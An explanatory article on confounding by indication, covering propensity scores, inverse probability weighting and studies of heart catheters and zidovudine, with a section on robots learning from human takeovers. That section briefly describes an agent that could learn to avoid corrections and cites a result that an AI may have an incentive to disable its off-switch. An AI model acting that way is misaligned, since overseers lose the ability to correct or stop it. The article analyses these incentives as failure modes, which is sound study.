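# Confounding by indication in clinical records and its lessons for agents that learn from human corrections

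## How an unrecorded reason for acting misleads a learner

Confounding by indication is a bias that arises when the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. The "indication" is whatever made the treatment seem necessary. Doctors tend to give strong treatments to patients who look likely to do badly, and those predictions are often right. Anyone who later compares treated with untreated patients is therefore comparing sicker people with healthier ones, and a drug that saves lives can appear to increase deaths. Epidemiologists coined the term and still disagree about how widely it applies.

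The bias matters more as researchers use routine records to answer questions they once answered with experiments. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* (Ajabnoor, 2026), a review of research on medicines in everyday use, describes American and European drug regulators using evidence from health records, insurance claims and registries in their decisions. The same structure appears when a machine learns from a log of human choices, such as a robot that trains on the occasions when a supervisor took over its controls.

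The treatment is the action whose effect is in question, and the outcome is what happens afterwards, here death or survival. The record is whatever somebody wrote down or a device stored. A policy is a rule for choosing the treatment from what the chooser knows. Doctors follow one, though they usually cannot spell it out, and it is called the behaviour policy because it produced the record. A hidden reason, or "unobserved confounder", is information that influenced the doctor's choice, affects the outcome and is unavailable to the learner. A naive learner is a person or an algorithm that treats the recorded association between action and outcome as the effect of the action.

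The word "effect" needs a definition that does not lean on the log. The usual one rests on potential outcomes. For each patient, write Y¹ for the outcome with treatment and Y⁰ for the outcome without it, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. The treatment has an effect on that patient if the two differ. Nobody ever sees both, since a patient either gets the treatment or does not, so researchers settle for an average over a group:

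E[Y¹] − E[Y⁰]

This is the death rate if everybody received the treatment minus the death rate if nobody did. With A = 1 for treated patients and A = 0 for the rest, the log yields a different quantity:

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]

The first expression compares one population with itself under two policies, while the second compares two different sets of people. Hernán and Robins's textbook, *Causal Inference* (2024), illustrates the difference with twenty relatives of Zeus. Ten would die if all of them received a heart transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet in the imagined records, 7 of the 13 recipients die, compared with 3 of the other 7, as one would expect if the sicker relatives received the transplants.

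A diagram of the problem has three points, for severity, treatment and death, with an arrow from each cause to what it affects. The arrow from treatment to death is the treatment's effect. Severity has an arrow to treatment, because the doctor reacts to it, and another to death, because severe illness kills. Treatment and death are therefore connected both by the direct arrow and by a path through severity, which *Causal Inference* calls a backdoor path. If the record includes severity, an analyst can close this path by comparing severe patients with severe patients and mild with mild. Otherwise the path stays open, and the logged association mixes the drug's effect with the doctor's judgement. This bias can arise without anyone making a mistake, and it "results from good medical practice", according to *Propensity Score Methods for Confounding Control in Observational Studies*, a 2024 guide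 to studying Covid-19 drugs.

### A thousand patients with the same chart

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with identical charts, half are severely ill, which the doctor can see at the bedside but does not record. The doctor treats 400 of the 500 severe patients and 100 of the 500 mild ones. Treatment lowers the risk of death in both groups, from 40% to 30% in the severe patients and from 8% to 6% in the mild ones.

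| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 6 (6%) | 400 | 32 (8%) |
| Everyone (all the log contains) | 500 | 126 (25.2%) | 500 | 72 (14.4%) |

The learner sees only the bottom row, where the death rate is 10.8 percentage points higher among treated patients than among untreated ones. The drug actually lowers the death rate by six percentage points. If everyone were treated, 150 severe and 30 mild patients would die, or 18% of all patients. If no one were treated, 200 severe and 40 mild patients would die, or 24%.

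The misleading gap splits exactly into two parts:

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = (E[Y¹ | A = 1] − E[Y⁰ | A = 1]) + (E[Y⁰ | A = 1] − E[Y⁰ | A = 0])

The first bracket is the effect of treatment on the patients who received it. Without treatment, 168 of those 500 patients (33.6%) would have died, so treatment lowered their death rate by 8.4 percentage points. The second bracket is the difference in the two groups' risk of death without treatment. That risk was 33.6% for the treated patients and 14.4% for those the doctor left untreated, a difference of 19.2 points. Adding −8.4 and 19.2 gives the 10.8-point difference in the log.

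A naive learner concludes from the bottom row that it should never treat. From the log, it expects this policy to lower the death rate from the doctor's 19.8% to 14.4%, saving 54 lives per thousand patients. The real death rate under the policy is 24%, which means 42 more deaths per thousand than under the doctor. Forecasting a new policy's results from another policy's data is known as off-policy evaluation, and here the forecast death rate is 9.6 points too low. Treating everyone would have saved more lives than the doctor did, at least in this example, which leaves out side effects and cost.

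Even a moderate preference for treating severe patients can hide the drug's benefit. Suppose the doctor treats a share p of the severe patients and 1 − p of the mild. The recorded difference in death rates is then 0.56p − 0.34, which crosses zero at a p of about 0.61. The drug therefore looks almost useless if the doctor treats 60% of the severe patients and 40% of the mild, and a much stronger preference makes it look dangerous. *Causal Inference* gives a similar example in which aspirin halves the risk of death, but people who take it die one and a half times as often as people who don't, because doctors prescribe it to those at high risk. In the book's example, a physician who stops prescribing aspirin because of the second figure alone can expect a malpractice suit.

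### Why a larger log does not help

With 1,000 patients, the usual 95% confidence interval around the logged gap runs from about 5.9 to 15.7 points. With 100,000 patients of the same kind, it runs from about 10.3 to 11.3, so the estimate is much more precise but still wrong. A randomized trial of the same 1,000 patients would be far more accurate. On average it would put the effect at −6 points, with an interval from about −11 to −1, because roughly half of each arm would be severe cases whether or not anyone recorded severity.

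Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated this problem in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* They modelled patients on mechanical ventilators, made sicker patients more likely to be treated, and adjusted for severity with an imperfect risk score, whereas the investigator in the example above has no score at all. They measured the score's accuracy by how often it ranks a patient who dies above one who survives, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With an accuracy of 0.70 and a treatment that had no effect, about half of the simulated studies of 1,000 patients found statistically significant harm when the preference for treating sicker patients was mild, and nearly 90% did when it was strong. With 10,000 patients, all of them did in both cases. An accuracy of 0.76 was generally enough to prevent this in the simulated population,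 but large studies with a strong preference needed 0.85 when the researchers changed the spread of risk among patients, so an investigator can't call any accuracy safe in advance.

Their unadjusted results also suggest that the 1,000-patient example is not an outlier. Under the strong tilt, a treatment that reduced the odds of death by 20% appeared to double them, which matches the odds ratio of 2.0 in the bottom row of the table.

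A second hospital could produce the same log for a different reason. Suppose its 1,000 patients really are all alike, the doctor decides whom to treat by tossing a coin, and the drug raises the risk of death from 14.4% to 25.2%. Its log also has 126 deaths among 500 treated patients and 72 among 500 untreated patients, but here the naive learner is right about the drug. The data can't show which hospital they came from, and testing the learner on fresh records from either one will only confirm its figures.

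Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for decisions made in steps. They use the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards), where a "state" sums up everything in the past that matters for the future. For any environment with hidden common causes of the kind they study, another environment exists with the same logged transitions and average rewards, but in which the actions have different effects. In their worked example, the model fitted to the log recommends the opposite of the correct action in both states, "however many samples are provided". Off-policy learning usually rules this out by assuming "no unmeasured confounder", that is, no hidden reason. This assumption has to come from knowledge of how people made the decisions, because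 no number of logged decisions can establish it.

Adding a column for severity would completely fix the problem in the example, which adding more rows cannot do. But the wrong column can make an estimate misleading, as Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) show in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*. Researchers who want the effect of smoking in pregnancy on infant death might adjust for birthweight, which predicts death very well. Smoking itself lowers birthweight, though, and after the adjustment it appears to protect small babies. An algorithm that selects columns by how well they predict will include birthweight.

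### The same numbers with an overseer

Now let the 1,000 patients be 1,000 episodes in which an agent, say a delivery robot, carries out a task while a human overseer watches. The overseer can correct the agent by stopping it, taking over or changing its action. The agent's sensors return the same readings in every episode, but half the episodes have a hazard that only the overseer can detect, perhaps ice on a ramp. The overseer corrects the agent in 400 of the hazardous episodes and 100 of the harmless ones. Corrections lower the failure rate from 40% to 30% when there is a hazard and from 8% to 6% when there is none.

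The same figures apply here. Corrected episodes fail 25.2% of the time and uncorrected ones 14.4%. An agent that reads this log naively will conclude that corrections cause failure. If it can learn to avoid them, it will expect its failure rate to fall to 14.4%, but the rate would be 24% if no episodes were corrected.

Human overseers do at least seem to have an "indication" for stepping in. *MILE* (2025), a method for training robots on human takeovers, models the operator as someone who steps in when they predict that the robot is about to fail. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested this pattern with eight participants who knew how to operate robots remotely. They supervised a simulated robot through three tasks while it trained, and its progress was lower just before a takeover than at other times. Corrections were therefore concentrated in periods when the robot was doing badly, much as treatment is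 concentrated among sick patients.

That experiment differs from the clinical case in two ways. First, a robot's own log can capture a stall, so the stall may be a recorded reason, which a careful learner could adjust for. Second, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, judged against a reference that the researchers had trained until it stopped improving. In the 1,000 episodes every group gains from correction, whereas real corrections help on balance but often fail to improve on the robot's action. A learner that sees corrected episodes go badly therefore has to consider both a hidden hazard and a poor correction as explanations, and the log alone will not be enough to tell which is right.

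Driving offers a better example of a reason that is truly hidden. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, point to unlogged road and weather conditions that affect both whether a driver brakes and whether there is an accident. Braking and accidents are then correlated in the data mostly because of those conditions, not because of any effect of braking. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) describes another source of the same problem, in which the people or machines that produced the log had better sensors than the agent that learns from it.

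Better logging would remove part of the problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, calls for takeover records that separate the operator's actions from the robot's, preserve the state that triggered the takeover and identify the purpose of the correction. In the example, a note reading "ice on ramp" would give the learner the first two rows of the table. The survey also warns that an episode that ends well after a takeover is still assisted, even if the robot performed the last part alone, and that fewer takeovers do not mean a better robot if failures are increasing.

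In the cases so far, an estimation error leaves the agent with a false belief about corrections. Unequal information can cause trouble even without a false belief. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI assisting a human who can switch it off, when each sees only part of the situation. It proves that the AI may have an incentive to disable the switch even when the human is perfectly rational.

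### Effects, copies and forecasts

A learner might use a log to estimate the effect of an action, copy the expert's behaviour, or predict the outcome, and an unrecorded reason for acting harms each task in a different way. People easily confuse these tasks because the same data and often the same software serve all three. Hernán and colleagues divide data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction. Estimating an effect requires counterfactual prediction, which means predicting what would happen if the world were different. Copying is not on their list, but it is also a kind of prediction, with the expert's action as its target instead of the patient's outcome. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) states the general rule that success at one task does not establish success at another.

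Estimates of effects suffer the most, and in the example even the sign is wrong. Hernán and colleagues make an exception for systems whose rules are known, such as the board game Go, where an algorithm that predicts well can also work out what a different move would have led to. They put self-driving cars in the same class, because the algorithm can use physics to predict what will happen if nobody brakes. This seems to conflict with the unlogged road conditions in Liao and colleagues, but both can be right. Physics gives the stopping distance on a known surface, and the prediction becomes difficult when the log doesn't record the surface.

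Someone who copies the doctor from the charts alone does much better than the naive learner. The copier sees identical patients, half of whom get the drug, and so treats half of them at random. Of every thousand patients, 175 severe and 35 mild ones die, a death rate of 21%, compared with the naive learner's 24%. The copier avoids the naive learner's mistake because it never draws a conclusion about whether the drug works. It still loses 12 more patients per thousand than the doctor, who treats exactly as often but can see which patients are severe.

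Copies can fail more badly when the record contains a false clue. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, trained copies of an expert that steers a four-legged robot through a maze. The expert knows which way the robot faces. The copy doesn't, but it has a compass whose reading shifts with a hidden wind. In the training data, the compass reading is correlated with the expert's turns, so an ordinary copy learns to turn right when the needle points east, and it walks into walls when the wind changes. Standard methods had close to zero success. Methods that used knowledge of the causal structure to leave out the compass reached 90% of the expert's success rate on average across the tasks. Because the researchers built the wind and the compass into these tasks, the results show that the failure can be nearly total but are little evidence of how often it happens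 in practice.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes hidden factors that the expert knew about but the log left out from noise that affects both the situation and the expert's actions without the expert seeing it. A learner trained without the omitted factors misses some of the expert's discernment. It may also reproduce the effects of the noise as though the expert had intended them, and if the noise persists through the whole log, no method can tell those effects from what the expert intended.

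Of the three, prediction is the least affected by an unrecorded reason, as long as the doctor keeps choosing patients the same way. In the example, "Treated patients with this chart die 25.2% of the time" is a correct forecast. The hidden reason even improves it, because 80% of the treated patients are severe, so treatment serves as a stand-in for unrecorded severity. Hernán and colleagues mention that an earlier hospital stay predicts death among heart patients in a similar way, which is no reason to keep people out of hospital. The forecast fails when the treatment policy changes. If the hospital starts treating everyone, the model still predicts a death rate of 25.2%, but the actual rate is 18%. If it stops treating anyone, the model predicts 14.4%, but the actual rate is 24%.

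## Naming the bias and adjusting for recorded reasons, 1983 to 2000

The epidemiologist Olli Miettinen introduced the term "confounding by indication" in his 1983 paper *The Need for Randomization in the Study of Intended Effects*. An intended effect is a change in the outcome that the treatment is meant to influence, such as fewer strokes from a drug that lowers blood pressure. He starts from the pattern described earlier, in which doctors treat the patients with the worse outlook. The better doctors judge the outlook, the more the treated patients differ from the untreated ones.

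In principle, an analyst could remove the difference by adjusting for the doctor's reasons. Miettinen thought this was rarely feasible because the reasons are too complex and subtle. A decision to treat high blood pressure depends on readings from several visits and on family history, headaches, stress, diet and exercise. With randomization, nobody has to list the reasons, because a coin toss is unrelated to any of them.

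In Britain from 2000 to 2002, the maternal death rate was 17.2 per 100,000 after caesarean delivery and 4.8 per 100,000 after vaginal delivery. Reviewers examined each death and found that a serious complication had usually made the caesarean necessary. One woman's blood pressure reached 220/120 before the operation, and she had abdominal pain and a great deal of protein in her urine. She later died of a brain haemorrhage. Adjusting for blood pressure would capture only part of what her doctors were reacting to.

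Confounding by indication is not a problem for every treatment. All Rh-negative mothers with Rh-positive babies need an injection of immune globulin, which stops the mother's immune system from attacking the blood of later babies. That indication has no degrees of severity for a doctor to weigh, so mothers who got the injection are comparable with mothers who missed it. Doctors also don't need a trial to see that glucose wakes a patient from a coma caused by low blood sugar, because the effect is large and quick.

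Studies of side effects are less prone to the bias, especially when nobody foresaw the side effect. Doctors can't steer a drug towards or away from patients because of a risk they don't know about. *Assessment and Control for Confounding by Indication in Observational Studies* (Psaty, Koepsell and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of the early contraceptive pill, which unexpectedly caused blood clots. Being prone to clots was not a reason to take the pill, so comparing users with non-users was reasonably fair. MacMahon and Collins, in *Reliable assessment of the effects of treatment on mortality and major morbidity*, also consider observational studies important for finding large, rare side effects that have little to do with the reason for treatment.

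The protection weakens once doctors learn of a side effect. They avoid giving aspirin to people who have had a stomach bleed, so the non-users in a study include more people who are prone to bleeding, and aspirin looks safer than it is. This reverse problem, confounding by contraindication, is often easier to fix, because the analyst can exclude everyone with an earlier bleed. The same records may therefore be reliable for studying one outcome of a drug but not another, depending on which outcome doctors were considering when they decided whether to prescribe it.

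Miettinen's concern is still current. In an editorial, Sørensen (2025) writes that many observational studies are vulnerable to uncontrolled confounding, and argues that medicine needs them as well as trials.

### What the term came to cover

By 1999 epidemiologists were using "confounding by indication" for at least three situations. One is severity, where all the patients have the same disease but the sicker ones get the drug. Fenoterol, an inhaled asthma drug, came under suspicion in the 1980s because its users were more likely to die of asthma. A later study found that deaths rose in much the same way with the dose of a rival inhaler, which suggested that heavy use of either was a sign of dangerous asthma.

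Other authors applied the term to protopathic bias, in which a patient takes a drug for an early symptom of an undiagnosed disease. For example, someone with an undetected stomach cancer takes antacids for the pain, and the antacids later appear to have caused the cancer. Still others used the term for selection bias, which arises from how people enter or leave a study. The distinctions matter because these biases need different remedies. A better severity score helps with the asthma patients but not with the antacid study, where the analyst would do better to ignore any drug the patient started shortly before the diagnosis.

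A dispute over blood pressure drugs shows how much an analyst can do when critics say which reason for prescribing they suspect of biasing a result. Psaty and several of his co-authors had studied patients with treated hypertension at a health cooperative in the Puget Sound area of Washington State. They found that patients who had had a first heart attack were more likely to be taking short-acting calcium channel blockers than patients who hadn't. Critics argued that the drug was only a marker for angina, a chest pain that comes from poor blood supply to the heart. Doctors also prescribe these drugs for angina, which is itself a major risk factor for heart attacks.

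Psaty and colleagues answered in three ways. First, they left out patients with known cardiovascular disease and compared the remaining users of calcium channel blockers with users of diuretics, which are not a treatment for angina. The relative risk of a heart attack was 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.39). Second, they compared calcium channel blockers with beta-blockers, which doctors prescribe for both hypertension and angina. The relative risk was 1.78 before adjustment, 1.59 after adjustment for cardiovascular disease and 1.57 (1.21 to 2.04) after also adjusting for other risk factors. Third, they compared doses, and found that heart attacks were more common at higher doses of calcium channel blockers and less common at higher doses of beta-blockers. If a high dose were only a sign of severe hypertension, risk should have risen with the dose of both drugs.

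These checks deal well with angina, because a medical record usually shows whether someone has it. They deal less well with differences in how severe the angina or hypertension is, and Psaty and colleagues accepted that comparing two drugs for the same disease does not rule out such differences. They also calculated that an unknown factor present in 20% of patients would have to multiply the odds of a heart attack by about five, and the odds of getting the drug by about four, to explain the whole association.

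Vandenbroucke (2002), in *The history of confounding*, thinks anyone who calls a study confounded should say what the confounder is and how it works. That is a fair demand when the doctor's reason for treating has a name, such as angina, but it is harder to meet in the cases that worried Miettinen, where the doctor acts on an impression that even the doctor might not be able to describe.

### The propensity score

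Even when the reasons are recorded, adjusting for many of them at once is difficult. Twenty yes-or-no facts define more than a million types of patient, and most types will not include both a treated and an untreated person to compare. Vandenbroucke recounts that in 1976 Miettinen suggested condensing each patient's recorded facts into one number, the probability of getting the disease or of having had the exposure, and comparing patients with similar numbers.

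Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin worked out the theory for the probability of treatment in 1983, in *The Central Role of the Propensity Score in Observational Studies for Causal Effects*. If X stands for the recorded facts and A = 1 for treatment, the propensity score is

e(X) = P(A = 1 | X)

Their main result is that treated and untreated patients with the same score have, on average, the same mix of recorded facts. Patients with a score of 0.3 may be old men with kidney disease or young women with pneumonia, but each type has a 30% chance of treatment. On average, then, 30% of each type are treated, so the two types appear in the same proportions among the treated and the untreated. If the recorded facts also include every reason for treatment that affects the outcome, the remaining difference in outcomes between the groups is the effect of the treatment.

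Nobody knows the true score, so analysts estimate it, usually with logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with treatment as the outcome. They then match each treated patient with an untreated one who has a similar score, compare patients within bands of the score, or weight patients by it. Afterwards they check whether age, blood pressure and the other recorded facts are similar in the two groups.

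That check covers only the facts in the file. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with identical charts, half treated, every patient has an estimated score of 0.5. An analyst can match all 500 treated patients to untreated ones and balance the recorded facts perfectly, and the treated patients will still have a death rate 10.8 percentage points higher. If the doctor had recorded severity, the scores would have been 0.8 for severe patients and 0.2 for mild ones, and matching on them would have revealed the drug's benefit. An unrecorded reason may partly balance if it happens to correlate with something on the chart, but the analyst cannot check whether it did.

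### The right heart catheter

The best-known test of the method concerns the right heart catheter, or pulmonary artery catheter, a thin tube that doctors pass through a vein and the right side of the heart into the artery that leads to the lungs. Doctors use it to measure pressures and blood flow in very sick patients, which helps them choose fluids and drugs. American doctors were using about a million a year when Shah, Hasselblad and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Impact of the Pulmonary Artery Catheter in Critically Ill Patients* (2005).

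Many doctors were so convinced of the catheter's value that they would not let their patients be randomized. Guyatt's trial in Ontario, *A Randomized Control Trial of Right-Heart Catheterization in Critically Ill Patients* (1991), had 148 potentially eligible patients but randomized only 33. Attending physicians kept out 52 others because they felt ethically obliged to use the catheter. Ten of the 16 patients with a catheter died, as did 9 of the 17 without one, but the trial was far too small to show whether the catheter affected survival.

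Connors, Speroff and colleagues (1996), in *The effectiveness of right heart catheterization in the initial care of critically ill patients*, used observational data instead, following 5,735 adults in intensive care at five American teaching hospitals between 1989 and 1994. They estimated each patient's propensity to get a catheter in the first 24 hours and matched patients on it. Patients with a catheter had 1.24 times the odds of dying within 30 days (1.03 to 1.49). They also spent an average of 14.8 days in intensive care, against 13.0 for those without one, and their hospital stays cost $49,300, against $35,700. No group of patients appeared to benefit.

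Connors and colleagues estimated that a missing factor would have to raise both the risk of death and the chance of receiving a catheter sixfold to make a beneficial catheter look harmful. A much weaker factor could make a catheter with no effect look harmful. By the arithmetic that Psaty and colleagues used for heart attacks, a factor present in 40% of patients that multiplied both odds by 2.5 would be roughly enough to produce a ratio of 1.24.

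A later British study covered far more hospitals and found nearly the same thing. Harvey, Rowan and colleagues (2010), in *Using clinical databases to evaluate healthcare interventions*, asked ten senior intensive care doctors which facts influence the decision to insert a catheter, and included almost all of those facts in the score. They drew on 57 intensive care units and matched 1,024 catheter patients to 2,048 others whose scores were within 0.01. The groups were similar at the start, with median predicted risks of death of 60% and 61%. In hospital, 60% of the catheter patients died, compared with 54% of the matched patients, an odds ratio of 1.28 (1.06 to 1.55).

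The one reason for using a catheter that Harvey and colleagues couldn't include was how the patient's condition was changing. Doctors had said that they were more likely to use a catheter in a patient who was deteriorating or not responding to treatment. But the database had only the worst value of each measurement in the first 24 hours, so a stable patient and a deteriorating one could have the same readings. Harvey and colleagues added a measure of acid in the blood as a stand-in, but they had only a single value of that too, with no time attached.

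Randomized trials had meanwhile become possible. *Assessment of the clinical effectiveness of pulmonary artery catheters* (2005) reported PAC-Man, the largest in general intensive care. According to The Bottom Line's *PAC-MAN*, a summary on a website that reviews critical care trials, patients could enter only if their own doctor thought they should have a catheter. This rule deals with confounding by indication, because everyone in the trial had the indication, whatever it was, and chance decided who got the device. Hospital mortality was 68% with a catheter (346 of 506 patients) and 66% without one (333 of 507).

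| Study | Design | Patients | Ratio for death with a catheter (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connors and colleagues | Matched on propensity score | 5,735 before matching | Odds ratio 1.24 (1.03–1.49) |
| Harvey and colleagues | Matched on propensity score | 3,072 after matching | Odds ratio 1.28 (1.06–1.55) |
| PAC-Man | Randomized trial | 1,041 | Hazard ratio 1.09 (0.94–1.27) |
| Shah and colleagues | Pooled result of 13 randomized trials | 5,051 | Odds ratio 1.04 (0.90–1.20) |

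The numbers in the table alone don't prove that hidden severity misled the matched studies. PAC-Man's interval extends to 1.27, so it includes the 1.24 that Connors and colleagues found and ends just below the British study's 1.28. The pooled trials are more precise, but a gap as large as that between 1.24 and 1.04 would still arise by chance about one time in seven. More than half of the patients in the pooled trials were having surgery, so they also differ from the patients in the matched studies. Some observational studies had results close to those of the trials. Harvey and colleagues cite two with odds ratios of 1.05 and 1.04, although all the estimates they list, which range up to 1.54, are in the direction of harm.

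Hidden severity is the more likely explanation because the doctors themselves named a reason that was missing from the data. It also fits the pattern across patients, since in both matched studies the catheter looked worst in patients whose recorded facts were fairly reassuring. Harvey and colleagues found odds ratios of 1.79 and 1.96 in the two groups with lower predicted risk, but 0.89 in the group with the highest. A doctor who uses a catheter on a patient with reassuring numbers has probably noticed something that was not recorded. But the same pattern would appear if catheters really harmed patients who were less sick, so it is only a hint.

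The care patients received afterwards is also hard to interpret. In the British study, 44% of catheter patients had kidney support, compared with 25% of the others, and more of them had drugs to support the heart and circulation. Harvey and colleagues took this as a sign that the catheter group was sicker. But in the pooled randomised trials, having a catheter itself made the odds of getting drugs that strengthen the heartbeat 1.58 times as high. Adjusting for later drug treatment might therefore remove some of the catheter's own effect along with some confounding.

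The PAC-Man investigators had planned to test observational methods against their trial. The trial's ISRCTN registry entry describes a risk-adjusted analysis, by people who would not know the trial's result, to see how closely it matched the trial. The intensive care simulations by Sjoding and colleagues, discussed earlier, give a reason to doubt that such analyses will agree with trials. When a treatment truly lowered the odds of death by 20%, the average estimate wrongly showed harm once the severity score's accuracy fell to about 0.70 or 0.72. Scores that are more accurate than this overall often fall below it in particular groups of patients.

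### When treatment changes its own reasons

A catheter study involves one decision, but treating a chronic disease involves a new decision at every visit. Zidovudine, the first drug against HIV, is the standard example. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, so a low CD4 count is a sign of advanced infection. Doctors were more likely to start zidovudine when the count fell. The drug then raised the count, and the higher count influenced later decisions.

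CD4 count is therefore a confounder, because it affects both treatment and death, but it is also an intermediate step through which the drug works. Vandenbroucke notes that the investigator has to decide whether a variable is a confounder or an intermediate step, because no statistical model can distinguish the two. Since CD4 count is both, it is wrong to ignore it, which would mean comparing sicker men with healthier men, and also wrong to hold it constant, which would remove part of the drug's effect from the estimate.

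A small example shows the second mistake. Suppose a coin toss decides who starts the drug in January. By June, 30% of treated men and 60% of untreated men have a low CD4 count. From then on, 40% of men with a low count die, as do 10% of men with a high count, whether or not they took the drug. The death rate is 19% with the drug and 28% without it. But if the analyst compares men with the same count in June, the drug seems to do nothing, because its whole benefit came from keeping counts high.

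Ordinary adjustment can also err in the other direction, because holding the red blood cell count constant can create a false benefit. Zidovudine may lower the count, and so may weak bone marrow, which is itself dangerous. Among men with low counts, the drug may explain the low count in those taking it, while those not taking it are more likely to have weak marrow. The treated men will then tend to live longer even if the drug has no effect on survival.

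### Weighting by the probability of each decision

James Robins and his colleagues solved this by changing how much each person counts in the analysis, without holding anything constant. When there is only one treatment decision, each patient's weight is one divided by the probability of the treatment they actually received, given the recorded facts L.

Suppose the doctor in the earlier example had recorded severity. Each of the 400 severe patients who got the drug had an 80% chance of getting it, so each counts as 1.25 patients. Each of the 100 treated mild patients had a 20% chance, so each counts as five. The weighted treated group has 500 severe and 500 mild patients, of whom 180, or 18%, die. The same calculation for the untreated gives 24%. These are the death rates that would result from treating everybody and treating nobody, respectively. In the weighted population, which statisticians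 call a pseudopopulation, severity is unrelated to treatment.

In symbols, for a treatment a,

E[ 1(A = a) · Y / P(A = a | L) ] = E[Yᵃ]

where 1(A = a) is 1 for patients who received a and 0 for the rest. The proof takes two steps. For patients who received a, the outcome Y is the potential outcome Yᵃ, so one can replace Y with Yᵃ. Then, among patients with the same L, the average of 1(A = a) is P(A = a | L), and this cancels the denominator. The second step works only if treatment is unrelated to Yᵃ among patients with the same recorded facts. Otherwise sicker patients could be overrepresented among the treated in a way that the denominator doesn't capture.

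With a decision every month, the probabilities multiply:

W(t) = ∏ₖ 1 / P(Aₖ | A₀, …, Aₖ₋₁, L₀, …, Lₖ), for k = 0 to t

Here Aₖ is the treatment in month k and Lₖ is what the record contains just before that decision, including the latest CD4 count. The proof works backwards from the last month. Given everything on record up to that point, the last probability cancels as it did for a single decision. The same step removes the probability for the month before, and so on back to the start. This leaves the average outcome if everybody had followed a given plan, such as taking zidovudine throughout.

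The weight for each treatment decision uses the CD4 count only as it stood before that decision. The analysis does not compare men with the same later count, so the result includes any benefit that treatment produces by raising the count.

These weights can become very large, since a man who did something improbable every month stands for a great many others. Analysts therefore usually put a second probability on top:

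SW(t) = ∏ₖ P(Aₖ | A₀, …, Aₖ₋₁, V) / P(Aₖ | A₀, …, Aₖ₋₁, L₀, …, Lₖ)

where V contains only facts from the start of the study. Imagine a man who stays off the drug for two months and starts it in the third, after his CD4 count has dropped. Given his full record, the probabilities of those three events are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.216, so his plain weight is about 4.6. Given only his starting facts, they are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.081. His stabilized weight is 0.081 divided by 0.216, or about 0.38. He counts for less than one person because men whose counts have dropped are overrepresented among those who start.

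### The zidovudine study

Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, applied this method to the Multicenter AIDS Cohort Study. Men in that study had an examination and blood tests every six months. The analysis included 2,178 HIV-positive men who had neither AIDS nor antiretroviral treatment at the start. Over a median follow-up of 69 months, 1,296 started zidovudine and 750 died.

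A marginal structural model describes how the death rate would depend on treatment if everybody followed the same plan. It is "structural" because it refers to potential outcomes, and "marginal" because it averages over later CD4 counts. In this study the model was

λᵃ(t | V) = λ₀(t) · exp(β₁a(t) + β₂V)

The left side is the death rate in month t under treatment plan a for men with baseline characteristics V, and a(t) is 1 if the plan has them taking zidovudine then. So exp(β₁) is the death rate with continuous treatment divided by the death rate with none. The researchers split the follow-up into 143,194 person-months and fitted the model with stabilized weights. They also weighted for dropout, so that men who stayed in the study also represented similar men who left.

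| Analysis | Mortality rate ratio for zidovudine (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 (3.0–4.3) |
| Adjustment for facts at the start of the study | 2.3 (1.9–2.8) |
| Ordinary adjustment that also includes current CD4 count and other changing facts | 0.4 (0.3–0.5) |
| Marginal structural model with stabilized weights | 0.7 (0.6–1.0) |

Without adjustment, the death rate appears more than three times as high on zidovudine. Age, CD4 count, symptoms and other facts from the start of the study explain some of this difference, but the drug still appears to double the death rate, because most of the men who took it started later, when they had become sicker. In the weighted analysis, the death rate is about a quarter lower on the drug (a ratio of 0.74, with an interval of 0.57 to 0.96).

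Ordinary adjustment for the changing facts gives 0.4, a larger benefit than the weighted estimate shows. Hernán and colleagues explain that this figure has no causal interpretation, because earlier treatment had already affected the facts being adjusted for. Anyone who expected the drug to work might have found it more convincing than the weighted estimate, so finding an effect in the plausible direction is a weak test of the method.

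Plain weights gave almost the same ratio, 0.76, with an interval about 30% wider, from 0.54 to 1.05. At 24 months, a man's probability of having the treatment history he actually had ranged from 0.939 down to 0.002, so plain weights would have counted some men about once and others 500 times. The stabilized weights for treatment ranged from 0.14 to 6.67.

The method has limits even when the records are complete. It fails if some patients are certain to get the treatment, because there are no similar untreated patients to compare them with. It needs a correct model of every monthly decision, and it can be unreliable when a few people have extreme weights. Hernán and colleagues also found it poorly suited to plans that change with the patient's condition, such as stopping a drug after a toxic reaction, although most real treatment works that way. For such plans, they recommended a related method,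 the structural nested model.

### The assumption behind the weights

The backward proof depends at each step on a condition known as sequential ignorability. For every treatment plan a and every month k,

Yᵃ ⊥ Aₖ | A₀, …, Aₖ₋₁, L₀, …, Lₖ

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Among men with the same recorded history up to month k, those who get the drug that month must have the same prospects under any given plan as those who don't. A doctor may treat sicker men more often, as long as the record shows that they are sicker.

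In the zidovudine study, the assumption had to hold every month, but the men came for tests only every six months. If a man got visibly worse between two visits and his own doctor started the drug for that reason, the latest recorded CD4 count would not show the decline, and the weighted analysis would treat the doctor's decision as a matter of chance. Hernán and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is never exactly true in practice, and sometimes not even approximately.

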